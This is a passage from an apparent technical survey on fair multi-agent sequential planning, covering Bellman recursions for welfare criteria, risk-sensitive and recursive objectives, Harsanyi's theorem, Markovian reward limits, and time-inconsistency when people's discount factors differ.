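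Kumar and Yeoh tested decay in a simulation with ten people and two items per step, in which two people always valued the items highly. They trained PPO agents for a million steps, with a reward based mainly on changes in the welfare of the record. With a full record, the agents learned fair policies in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents without memory. With decay, agents learned fair policies at every episode length tested. A decay factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, while max-min welfare needed 0.99.

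This is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm has trouble using large running totals, but not that full records are unworkable. Each person's range of totals grows only in proportion to episode length, and a million training steps contain only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Recording the gaps between totals instead of the totals themselves might also have helped.

Decay changes the objective as well as the state. If the planner adds up undiscounted changes in the welfare of a decaying record, the sum telescopes to the welfare of the final record, which mostly reflects the most recent steps. With a half-life of 6.6 steps, a planner could neglect someone for most of a long episode and make up for it near the end. Discounting the changes prevents this by turning the objective into an average of welfare over all dates, as in *The AI Economist*.

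Kumar and Yeoh support decay with psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. How people judge doesn't establish how a planner ought to treat them. Kumar and Yeoh also accept that a full record suits long-term health care or education funding, where old disparities matter. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to have countries progress at the same rate and used past deliveries as an input to its allocation algorithm. Decay is easier to defend when people come and go, or when an old advantage no longer makes anyone better off.

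## General conditions for a recursion without memory of the past

Keeping a record of what people have received restores the Bellman equation but makes the state space much larger. **A planner can do without the record only if, on the original states, the value of a plan is a function of the present reward and the value of the continuation, and increases with the value of the continuation.** The continuation is the rest of the plan, starting from the next state. For realized totals, only two kinds of welfare function meet this condition, and neither is averse to inequality.

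### Backward induction over a finite horizon

Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, write the function as $H(s,a,v)$, where $v$ lists the continuation value of each possible next state. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $H$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $v$. To pass the test, $H$ must never fall when any entry of $v$ rises.

The planner can then work backwards from the last date:

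$$V_t(s) = \max_a H(s,a,V_{t+1}).$$

Suppose $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the highest value that any plan can reach from each next state $s'$. A plan that starts with action $a$ has continuation values no higher than these, so its value is at most $H(s,a,V_{t+1})$. The planner reaches this limit by following the best continuation from every next state. Choosing the best $a$ therefore gives the highest possible value from $s$, and the same argument applies at every earlier date. The argument doesn't require linearity or discounting.

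The welfare of expected totals (CES) fails the test because today's utilities and the welfare from tomorrow on do not determine the welfare from today. Passing back more than one number solves only part of the problem. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed policy has a Bellman equation for any summary that can be built up one reward at a time. One example is the average reward, which can be computed from the number of steps and the sum of rewards.

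Finding the best policy also requires that adding a reward never reverse the ranking of two continuations. Suppose one continuation pays 4 once and another pays 3 ten times. Their averages are 4 and 3, but after an initial reward of 0 the averages are 2 and 2.73. Similarly, when welfare is a function of people's total utilities, the totals obey a recursion, but adding today's utilities can change which continuation has the higher welfare.

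A recursion that is correct when rewards are certain can also fail when they are random. On a known path, the lowest reward from today on is the smaller of today's reward and the lowest reward from tomorrow on. Suppose the rewards are 5, then 10, then either 10 or 0 with equal probability. The expected lowest reward is 2.5. A planner who takes an expectation at each step gets 5 for the last two steps, and then $\min(5,5) = 5$ for the whole plan. That planner would choose this plan over a certain 4 at every step, even though the certain 4 has a higher expected lowest reward. Tang and colleagues describe an early method for maximizing the best reward that had a similar error, and later methods that avoid it by enlarging the state.

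### What an infinite horizon adds

Without a last date, the planner has nowhere to start the backward calculation, and monotonicity is no longer enough. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the planner maximizes the probability of a positive total reward. At each step, the planner can take a reward of 1 and end the process, or take nothing and face the same choice again. The Bellman equation is $V = \max\{1, V\}$, and $V = 1$ solves it. At this value, waiting looks as good as taking the reward, because the planner can take it later, but a planner who waits at every step gets nothing.

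Discounting the continuation value rules this out. If raising every continuation value by $c$ raises $H$ by at most $\gamma c$, with $\gamma < 1$, the update is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies as before. The discounting can be nonlinear. Van Hasselt and colleagues use values of the form $\mathbb{E}[r + g(v')]$, which give a contraction if the slope of $g$ stays between 0 and a constant below 1.

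*Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2020) requires only that discounting bring any two values closer together by an amount that depends on the gap between them. This weaker condition allows $g(v) = \log(1+v)$ for positive values, even though its slope is 1 at zero.

Some recursions in economics meet neither condition. Ren and Stachurski instead require $H$ to be convex in $v$ and values to have an upper bound $w$ such that $H(s,a,w)$ is always below $w(s)$ by at least some fixed amount. Maximizing over actions preserves convexity, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. With some continuity conditions, these assumptions guarantee a unique continuous solution within the bounds and an optimal stationary policy. Value iteration converges to the solution at a geometric rate. For minimization problems, concavity and a lower bound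 play the same roles. The waiting example satisfies convexity but has no suitable upper bound, because waiting returns any value unchanged.

### The test for realized totals

We first ask which welfare functions allow expected welfare of realized totals (ECS) to be computed recursively without a record of past utilities when there is no discounting. Let $x$ be the list of people's utilities so far and $Y$ the random list of their future totals.

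The planner ranks futures by $\mathbb{E}[W(x+Y)]$. Without a record, this ranking must be the same for every $x$, so it must match the ranking by $\mathbb{E}[W(Y)]$. Two functions rank all gambles identically only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For each $x$, there must therefore be numbers $A(x)$ and $B(x) > 0$ such that

$$W(x+y) = A(x) + B(x)\,W(y) \quad\text{for every } y.$$

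Four steps determine $W$, apart from the trivial case in which it is constant:

1. Subtract a constant from $W$ so that $W(0) = 0$. Setting $y = 0$ gives $A(x) = W(x)$, and the equation becomes $W(x+y) = W(x) + B(x)W(y)$.
2. Since $x+y = y+x$, exchanging $x$ and $y$ must give the same result. Therefore $W(x)\,[B(y)-1] = W(y)\,[B(x)-1]$.
3. If $B$ equals 1 everywhere, then $W(x+y) = W(x) + W(y)$. If $W$ is continuous, it must be a weighted sum.
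4. Otherwise, pick some $y$ with $B(y) \neq 1$. Step 2 then gives $W(x) = k\,[B(x)-1]$ for a constant $k$. Substituting this into step 1 gives $B(x+y) = B(x)B(y)$. The logarithm of $B$ is therefore additive, so it is a weighted sum.

Suppose welfare rises with each person's utility. Up to an added constant and a positive multiple, the only possibilities are then

$$W(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad W(u) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\exp\left(-\lambda \sum_i w_i u_i\right),$$

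with positive weights and $\lambda \neq 0$. A positive $\lambda$ makes the planner averse to risk in the weighted sum, and a negative one makes the planner seek it.

Neither function is averse to inequality. With equal weights, both treat (10, 0) and (5, 5) as equally good, because the exponential depends only on the sum. The table compares three prospects for two people, each with a weight of 1. The certainty equivalent is the certain sum that the planner considers as good as the gamble.

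| Prospect | Expected sum | Certainty equivalent, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Expected max-min welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10), equally likely | **10** | **10** | 0 |
| (10, 10) or (0, 0), equally likely | **10** | 5.7 | **5** |
| (4, 4) for certain | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The exponential planner ranks the first gamble highest because its sum is certain, even though one person always gets nothing. The planner ranks the gamble in which both people win or lose together lowest. Max-min welfare reverses the order of these two gambles.

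Applying an exponential to each person's utility separately produces inequality aversion, but the resulting function fails the test. An example is $W(u) = -\sum_i 2^{-u_i}$ with a choice between future totals of (1, 1) and (3, 0). If nobody has received anything, welfare is −1 for the first option and −1.125 for the second, so the first is better. If person 2 has already received 3, welfare is −0.56 for the first and −0.25 for the second, so the second is better. Earlier receipts multiply each person's term by a different factor, so no single $B(x)$ can represent their effect.

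### The one-person results and discounting

The derivation agrees with a result for one person by Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They consider continuous criteria that depend on the whole probability distribution of the total reward, over a finite horizon without discounting. To be suitable for dynamic programming, a criterion must have two properties:

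- Mixing two distributions with the same third one does not reverse their ranking.
- Adding the same certain amount to both does not reverse it either.

The mixing property requires the criterion to be an expected utility, and the property about certain amounts then leaves only the mean and exponential utility. An algorithm that stores the entire distribution of future rewards for each state can evaluate more criteria than ordinary dynamic programming, but it cannot optimize more of them exactly.

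With several people, the exponential criterion's Bellman equation in terms of certainty equivalents is

$$C_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_i w_i r_i(s,a) - \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\lambda C_{t+1}(s')} \right\}.$$

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach to MDPs in 1972. The certainty equivalent is also called the entropic risk measure, which is sometimes defined with the opposite sign.

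*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) gives a related uniqueness result for financial preferences that are consistent over time, depend only on the distribution of outcomes and rise by one dollar when wealth does. It also describes a benefit for a trading desk, which can follow the exponential criterion using only its current position and the state of the market, so an early loss doesn't change its later trades. This is a drawback for a planner who wants to compensate people for early losses.

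People who manage risk often prefer criteria that are easier to interpret, such as the probability of falling below a threshold. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, approximate these by solving the exponential problem for every risk parameter. This is feasible because the best policy changes at only finitely many values of $\lambda$. For a total $S$ and a threshold $T$, the method uses the bound

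$$\Pr(S \le T) \le e^{\lambda T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda S}\right] \quad\text{for } \lambda > 0,$$

and looks for the policy and $\lambda$ that make the right-hand side smallest. A planner could use this to reduce the risk of a low group total, but it would not reveal how the total was divided.

With discounting, the risk parameter in the exponential case changes over time. After $h$ steps, the total still to come is multiplied by $\gamma^h$ when valued from the start, so the risk parameter for the remaining problem is $\lambda\gamma^h$. (Marthe and colleagues give the exponent as $-h$, which would be correct if $h$ counted the steps remaining.) With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an even gamble between group totals of 20 and 0 has a certainty equivalent of 5.7 today and 8.3 after ten steps. A planner offered a certain 8 would take it today but choose the gamble ten steps later.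 The planner therefore needs to know the date, but not what people have already received.

If the policy must also be independent of the date, only the weighted sum works. Such a policy requires that multiplying all future utilities by $\gamma$ leave the ranking of gambles unchanged, which isn't true for the exponential. One way to keep a stationary policy is to apply the same $\lambda$ at every step and discount the resulting certainty equivalent, but this is no longer the exponential utility of the discounted total. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning from recorded data with a recursive criterion of this kind.

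### What a record can and cannot repair

Keeping a record of past receipts allows the ranking of futures to depend on them. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this record "stock" and divide it by $\gamma$ at each step to express past receipts in present units. Even with this record, their dynamic programming method works in every MDP over a finite horizon if and only if the criterion is *indifferent to mixtures* and *indifferent to $\gamma$*. Their results also cover lists of rewards, so they apply to several people.

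Indifference to $\gamma$ means multiplying all totals by the discount factor never reverses a ranking. ECS satisfies this condition with max-min, Gini or geometric-mean welfare because these functions are homogeneous. ECS with $\sum_i \log(u_i+1)$ does not satisfy it, so the planner has to track the date as well.

Indifference to mixtures means that if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good when chance picks the starting point. Every expected welfare criterion has this property, but CES does not. In the earlier weather example, (4, 4) has higher max-min welfare than (10, 0) or (0, 10) once the planner knows the weather. The day before, however, a plan that gives (10, 0) if it is wet and (0, 10) if it is dry has higher max-min welfare than (4, 4), at 5 against 4. A record of what each person has received cannot help, because nobody has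 received anything yet.

For an infinite horizon with discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues also assume that the criterion is Lipschitz, which again excludes the geometric mean. They leave open whether this assumption is necessary, though the waiting example shows that the other two conditions are not enough.

### Defining value by a recursion

A planner can choose a recursion first and let it define the objective, instead of looking for a recursion that computes a given objective. In economics, this approach goes back to Tjalling Koopmans, who gave axioms under which the value of a path is a function of today's utility and the value of the path from tomorrow on. David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended it to risk by replacing tomorrow's value with its certainty equivalent.

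One reason for doing this is to separate attitudes to time and risk. As described earlier, a planner who adds up a concave function of welfare at each step becomes more cautious about risk as well as more averse to uneven paths. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, study a recursion with a separate parameter for each attitude. With $u(s,a) = W(\mathbf{r}(s,a))$ as the welfare of one step, it is

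$$V(s) = \max_a \left[(1-\gamma)\,u(s,a)^p + \gamma\,M(s,a)^p\right]^{1/p}, \qquad M(s,a) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\lambda V(s')}.$$

The exponent $p < 1$, with $p \neq 0$, sets the aversion to uneven welfare over time, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the aversion to risk. Economists call the expression in $p$ the CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") aggregator. This aggregator is unrelated to the criterion CES.

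A two-step example with $p = -1$, $\gamma = 1/2$ and a plain expectation in place of $M$ shows the effect of separating the attitude to unevenness over time from the attitude to risk. Welfare of 1 followed by 9 has a value of 1.8, so the planner prefers a steady 4. But a coin toss between a steady 1 and a steady 9 has a value of 5, so the planner prefers it to a steady 4. A planner who adds up $-1/u$ instead treats both the uneven path and the coin toss as equivalent to a steady 1.8.

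Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that this Bellman equation has exactly one solution when $u$ stays between two positive numbers. The equation for the value of each stationary policy also has exactly one solution. Together these results imply that, under standard continuity conditions, a policy that attains the maximum in every state is optimal.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's proof uses the property that multiplying a guess by some $c < 1$ multiplies the updated guess by at least $\psi(c)$, a number larger than $c$. The proof cannot rely on the usual contraction because an update can enlarge errors. For example, when $p = 1/2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $u = 100$, a small error in a continuation value of 1 grows by a factor of about 1.7 in a single update.

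This makes the solution unique. Suppose $v$ and $v'$ are both solutions, and let $c$ be the largest number no greater than 1 for which $v \ge c\,v'$ in every state. If $c$ were below 1, updating both sides would give $v \ge \psi(c)\,v'$, contradicting the choice of $c$. So $v \ge v'$, and the same argument with $v$ and $v'$ exchanged gives $v' \ge v$.

The result covers negative values of $p$, which matter in practice because estimates from data suggest values between −1 and −0.25. But it requires $u$ to be positive, which restricts its use for welfare. In the clinic example, a day in South has max-min welfare of 0, so the theorem does not apply with $p < 0$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak give a weaker condition that allows some zeros.

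### What a recursive value measures

A value defined this way generally differs from any expected total. Bäuerle and colleagues compare two ways to use a nonlinear discount function. If the planner discounts along each complete path and then takes the expectation, optimal policies can depend on the history. If the planner alternates expectation and discounting at every step, a stationary policy is optimal. The two objectives are the same when discounting is linear.

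Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate the difference with power discounting, which replaces $\gamma v$ by $(v+1)^\gamma - 1$ for positive values. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1, and another has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 200 and otherwise ends the process. Under linear discounting, the second action is always worth twice as much as the first. With $\gamma = 1/2$, power discounting gives 0.41 for the first and 0.13 for the second, so power discounting makes the planner averse to risk.

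The value can also depend on when the planner learns the outcome, even if the possible paths and their probabilities stay the same. In the two-step example, let welfare be 4 today and either 1 or 9 tomorrow with equal probability. The value is 4.4 if the planner learns the outcome tomorrow, but the average value is 3.6 if the planner learns it before today's step.

With several people, $V$ measures the value of the group's path of welfare from now on. It generally equals neither the welfare of people's expected totals nor the expected welfare of their realized totals, and it does not determine any single person's prospects.

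A recursive criterion that treats people alike and has no memory of the past also cannot reward taking turns, whatever its attitude to time or risk. As in the earlier max-min example, the continuation value doesn't show who will gain. A planner who wants to reward taking turns needs either a record of the past or a separate continuation value for each person.

### Expected utility, dynamic consistency and Harsanyi's theorem

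The same limits follow from axioms about rational choice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) starts from preferences over prospects, the random futures that result from following a policy from a given state.

Suppose these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The most disputed of them is *independence*, which says that if one prospect is better than another, mixing both with the same third prospect in the same proportion leaves it better. Suppose the preferences are also dynamically consistent. Then there are a reward $R(s,a)$ and a positive discount factor $\gamma(s,a)$ such that

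$$V(s,a,\Pi) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s',\Pi)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy after action $a$. Pitis calls this the generalized Bellman representation.

The reason is the same as for realized totals. Dynamic consistency makes today's ranking of continuations match tomorrow's. Both rankings follow expected utility, so today's value must be a positive multiple of tomorrow's plus a constant. The multiplier is the discount factor and the constant is the reward. The exponential criterion fits this form if the reward is zero, the discount factor is $\exp(-\lambda\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a))$ and the final value is −1.

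These axioms do not say how the planner should combine people. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 adds *Pareto indifference*: if every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. If the planner and each person also satisfy the expected utility axioms, the planner's value must be

$$V_\Sigma = c + \sum_i w_i V_i.$$

Under Pareto indifference, the planner's value depends only on the vector of individual values. Mixing two prospects averages each person's value and, by expected utility, also averages the planner's. The function from individual values to the planner's value must therefore be linear apart from a constant.

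Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, which Pitis accepts because someone might have malicious preferences. A stronger condition requires the planner to prefer one prospect to another whenever everyone does, so the group can't be worse off when everyone gains. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. When people share a discount factor, the weighted sum of their utilities has an ordinary Bellman equation.

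Max-min welfare is not linear, so each of the four criteria must violate at least one of these conditions. In the table, each person's value is the expected discounted total, and the states do not record the past.

| Criterion | Expected utility | Dynamic consistency | Pareto indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min SEC | yes | yes | no |
| Max-min SCE | no | no | no |
| Max-min CES | no | no | yes |
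| Max-min ECS | yes | no | no |
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | yes |

Stepwise welfare (SEC) violates Pareto indifference because it rates taking turns below equal shares at every step, even when each person's total is the same. ECS violates it because it rates a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) below a guaranteed (5, 5), although each person expects 5 either way. Adding a record makes ECS dynamically consistent, but it still violates Pareto indifference. CES respects what individuals expect but violates independence.

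### What a Markov reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the planner satisfies the axioms. They call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. They prove that if some Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a given criterion on value vectors, then some weighted sum of the individual rewards does too.

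This result holds partly because expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure. If two policies give everyone the same values, the criterion ranks them equally, so the new reward must give them the same total. A linear function that changes only when some person's value changes must be a weighted sum of those values, up to a constant.

For max-min welfare, Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward exists only if one person is never better off than anyone else under any policy. The mobile clinic meets this condition if it spends the first day in North, because person 2 then never has the higher total. Maximizing person 2's reward alone sends the clinic to South permanently, which is the best max-min plan. If the clinic spends the first day in South, person 1 has the lower total under every policy, so the planner needs a different reward.

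The theorem is about ranking every policy. Finding a reward that makes one given policy optimal is much easier, and Skalse and Abate show that such a reward exists for any deterministic stationary policy. They prefer the stricter standard because learning algorithms seldom find the exact optimum, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. The weaker standard may be enough for a planner who can compute the optimum, but the planner must know the best policy before constructing the reward.

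Their second theorem shows that if two rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions identically and $\gamma \ge 1/2$, then one discounted total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make a planner risk-averse by finding a new reward whose total is, say, the logarithm of the old total.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether this particular limit on $\gamma$ is necessary, but some limit is. Suppose three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 1.9 under another, with $\gamma = 0.1$. The first step at which two sequences differ then decides which total is larger, so both rewards rank all sequences identically, even though neither total is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

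The theorem also covers sequences that may be impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a new reward can produce any transformation of the total, because each state already determines the path that led to it.

### The value of a fair chance

The case for a linear welfare function depends on axioms including independence and dynamic consistency, both of which Pitis acknowledges are disputed. Diamond's 1967 example of Ann, Bob and the prize worth 4 is an objection to independence. If giving the prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either, so it rules out preferring the toss for its fairness.

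A standard reply is that this preference leads to endless tossing. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The planner can now give her the prize or toss again, which is the same choice as before. A planner who preferred the toss then should prefer it now and after every later toss, so nobody ever gets the prize.

Mark Machina answered this argument in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a single treat. The child who loses asks for another toss, and the mother replies that the child has already had a chance. Machina's view is that risks people have borne can still matter after the outcome is known. Treating the situation after the toss as a new problem assumes that they don't, which is the point in dispute.

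For example, under max-min CES, welfare before the toss is 2 because Ann and Bob each expect 2. Suppose Ann wins and the planner still counts the outcome in which Bob would have won, which had probability one half. Giving Ann the prize keeps the expected totals at (2, 2). Tossing again only when Ann wins would change them to (1, 3) and lower welfare to 1. The planner therefore keeps the result of the first toss, and the preference for a fair chance does not lead to endless tossing.

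Machina's answer makes the preference consistent, but the state must then include what could have happened, as with other CES plans. In this example, that means only the toss and what Bob stood to gain from it, but a long process may involve many such outcomes. Broome's suggestion to count the fair chance as part of Bob's utility also requires this information, unless the planner can credit Bob with the benefit at the moment of the toss.

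## Different discount factors and beliefs: why a weighted sum can also fail

A weighted sum of people's values has an ordinary Bellman equation if everyone has the same discount factor and assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose instead that person $i$ has a discount factor $\gamma_i$ of their own. If the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, adding up the individual Bellman equations gives

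$$\sum_i w_i V_i(s) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \sum_i w_i \gamma_i\, \mathbb{E}[V_i(s')].$$

The last term is a weighted sum of tomorrow's values, but its weights are $w_i\gamma_i$ instead of $w_i$. If everyone has the same discount factor, it factors out and leaves the original weights. When discount factors differ, a planner who reuses the original weights tomorrow gives impatient people more influence than they had in today's plan.

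### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that either works or plays at each step. There is only one state and nothing is random. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each step of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for each step of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Both have a weight of 1. The objectives could belong to two people who share the agent or to one person with mixed motives.

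| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

At the first step, play adds 0.5 to the sum and work adds 0.3. At the second step, play adds 0.25 and work adds 0.27, and work adds more at every step after that. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever.

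An agent that plans afresh at the second step faces the same problem as before, so it again decides to play once and start working at the next step. It does this at every step and never works. Its total is 1.00, the lowest in the table. (Pitis calls this the worst possible outcome, but working once and then playing forever gives only 0.80.)

No stationary policy achieves 3.20 either. Playing with probability $p$ at every step gives $3 - 2p$, so the best stationary policy is to always work. Treating the planners at different dates as players in a game doesn't help if their strategies ignore the past. Today's choice then has no effect on later choices, so each planner chooses play over work, and the total is again 1.00.

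### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. The theorem considers methods for combining individual preferences into a group preference. It keeps the conditions from the previous section, which are Pareto indifference, and expected utility and dynamic consistency for each person and the group. It then adds two more:

- The method works for every combination of individual preferences that satisfies expected utility and dynamic consistency.
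- Everyone's preferences count, so no weight is zero.

The theorem also assumes that preferences depend on the current state and the future, but not on how the process reached that state. If there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no method meets all these conditions.

The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Take two plans for tomorrow onwards, and let $d_i$ be the difference between their values for person $i$, measured tomorrow. Measured today, the difference is $\gamma_i d_i$, because today's reward is the same under both plans and cancels. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum, so its difference today is $w_1\gamma_1 d_1 + w_2\gamma_2 d_2$. But the group also has a Bellman equation, with some discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, so

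$$w_1\gamma_1 d_1 + w_2\gamma_2 d_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2).$$

If person 1 values two plans equally and person 2 does not, then $d_1 = 0$ and the equation reduces to $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. Similarly, two plans that only person 2 values equally give $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$. Mixing plans in the right proportions produces such pairs. All three discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the condition that the method works for any individual preferences.

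The work-and-play example contains both kinds of pair. Playing once and then working forever has the same play value, 0.5, as working once and then playing forever. Only their work values differ, so the group would need a discount factor of 0.9 to compare them consistently. The first plan also has the same work value, 2.7, as a lottery with a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of always playing. Only the play values of this pair differ, so the group would need a discount factor of 0.5.

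### Weights that change at every step

Pitis restores consistency by letting the weights depend on the past. If $w_i'$ is person $i$'s weight tomorrow, the same comparison of plans requires

$$w_i\gamma_i = \gamma_\Sigma\, w_i' \quad\text{for every person } i.$$

Each person's weight must therefore be multiplied at every step by that person's own discount factor. Dividing all the weights by a common $\gamma_\Sigma$ leaves their ratios unchanged. With $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$, the Bellman equation on the enlarged state is

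$$V(s,\mathbf{w}) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s',\mathbf{w}')\right] \right\}, \qquad w_i' = \gamma_i w_i.$$

No separate discount factor appears because the shrinking weights already discount the future.

In the example, the weights for play and work both start at 1 and become 0.5 and 0.9 after one step. The table compares three plans from the second step on.

| Plan from the second step | Weights reset to 1 and 1 | Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 |
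|---|---|---|
| Always work | 3.00 | **2.70** |
| Play once, then always work | **3.20** | 2.68 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the new weights, the agent starts working as planned. The 0.5 from the first step plus 2.70 gives 3.20, the value of the original plan.

This enlarged state adds only one number per person, so it is much smaller than a record of the whole history. If the discount factors are constant, a planner who knows the date can calculate every weight without storing it, because person $i$'s weight after $t$ steps is the original weight times $\gamma_i^t$. The running totals needed for the expected welfare of realized totals are harder to store because they depend on what each person has received. Pitis's model also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, and then the planner needs to store the weights.

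### The price of consistency

Under this rule, the most patient people gradually get almost all the weight. In the example, the weight on play falls to 56% of the weight on work after one step and to 0.3% after ten. A small difference in patience has the same effect more slowly. If two people have discount factors of 0.94 and 0.95, the less patient one has 35% of the other's weight after 100 steps and 0.5% after 500.

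Pakhnin (2021) explains in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that the same thing happens in standard growth models. When people consume separately and differ only in patience, any Pareto-optimal plan that gives everyone a positive initial weight eventually gives almost all consumption to the most patient person. Everyone else's consumption tends to zero, however small the differences in patience.

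The other drawback is that the preferences of the first period determine all later choices. The agent in the example works at the tenth step because it planned to at the first, although an agent that started at the tenth step with equal weights would play. Pitis considers treating each period as a separate generation and giving every generation a positive weight. With infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, a finite number of early generations can still determine which of two futures is chosen, because the combined weight of all generations after the first n approaches zero as n grows.

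Another approach is to ignore the starting date and choose the stationary policy with the highest average value over time. In the example, the agent then works forever, for a value of 3.00. Pitis objects that playing at the first step would raise the first period's value to 3.20 without lowering the value of any later period.

### Letting old weights fade

Pitis proposes two compromises between following the first plan forever and starting again at every step. Both rely on discounting, which makes the distant future count for little in the first period's value. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 steps, that value exceeds 3.00 whatever happens afterwards.

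One compromise is to reset the weights every $N$ steps. In the example, the agent then plays once in every $N$ steps. The other is *historical discounting*, which moves the weights part of the way back towards their original values at each step. If $y_i$ is person $i$'s current weight and $w_i$ is the weight that a planner starting afresh would use, the update is

$$y_i' = \eta\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\, y_i + (1-\eta)\, w_i.$$

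The planner keeps to the first plan when $\eta = 1$, and the weights reset at every step when $\eta = 0$. For values in between, the influence of each past period fades gradually.

In the work-and-play example, suppose $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$. The weight on work then stays at 1, and the agent plays whenever the weight on play is above 0.6. If $\eta$ is 0.9 or more, the agent plays once and then works forever. If $\eta$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays several times and then works forever. If $\eta$ is 0.6 or less, it always plays.

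Pitis tests the method on a variant in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the original taste for play changes to a taste for occasional play, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played recently. The last column gives the resulting plan's value under the first period's preferences.

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | First-period value |
|---|---|---|
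| 0.00 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
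| 1.00 | plays once, then always works | **3.200** |

In this example, historical discounting with $\eta = 0.9$ puts the first period's value only 3% below its best, and the agent switches to occasional play after 15 steps instead of never switching. The table does not show how much later periods gain, and a fair choice of $\eta$ would depend on that too.

The theory also leaves the group's discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ open. Pitis suggests several ways to set it, such as using the highest individual discount factor or making the weights add up to 1 at every step, and calls the choice a normative question. When $\eta = 1$, the choice doesn't affect behaviour because it rescales everyone's weights equally. With historical discounting, the choice matters because the planner adds old weights to new ones. In the original example, the agent eventually settles down to work only if $\eta$ exceeds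 0.6 when $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$, or 0.67 when $\gamma_\Sigma = 1$.

Pitis also asks whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that the planner should apply to everyone. Applying one would remove the conflict, but the planner would override people's own views about time.

### Collective choice in economics

Economists found the same conflict in groups that share a stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The household adds up their utilities to choose between 10 units today and 15 tomorrow. The total is 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow, so the household takes the 10 units. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the household prefers to wait for the 15.

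This pattern is called present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that it occurs with any weighted sum that gives positive weight to people with different discount factors but the same utility function. The sum discounts the next step by an average of the individual factors, but the most patient person has more and more influence on comparisons between later dates. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on utility $t$ steps ahead is

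$$\int_0^1 x^t\, dx = \frac{1}{1+t},$$

which is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

Jackson and Yariv also prove that other ways of combining utilities don't avoid the conflict. A smooth group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense must use one person's discount factor. When everyone has a different discount factor, that person is a dictator. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the result for every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining utilities.

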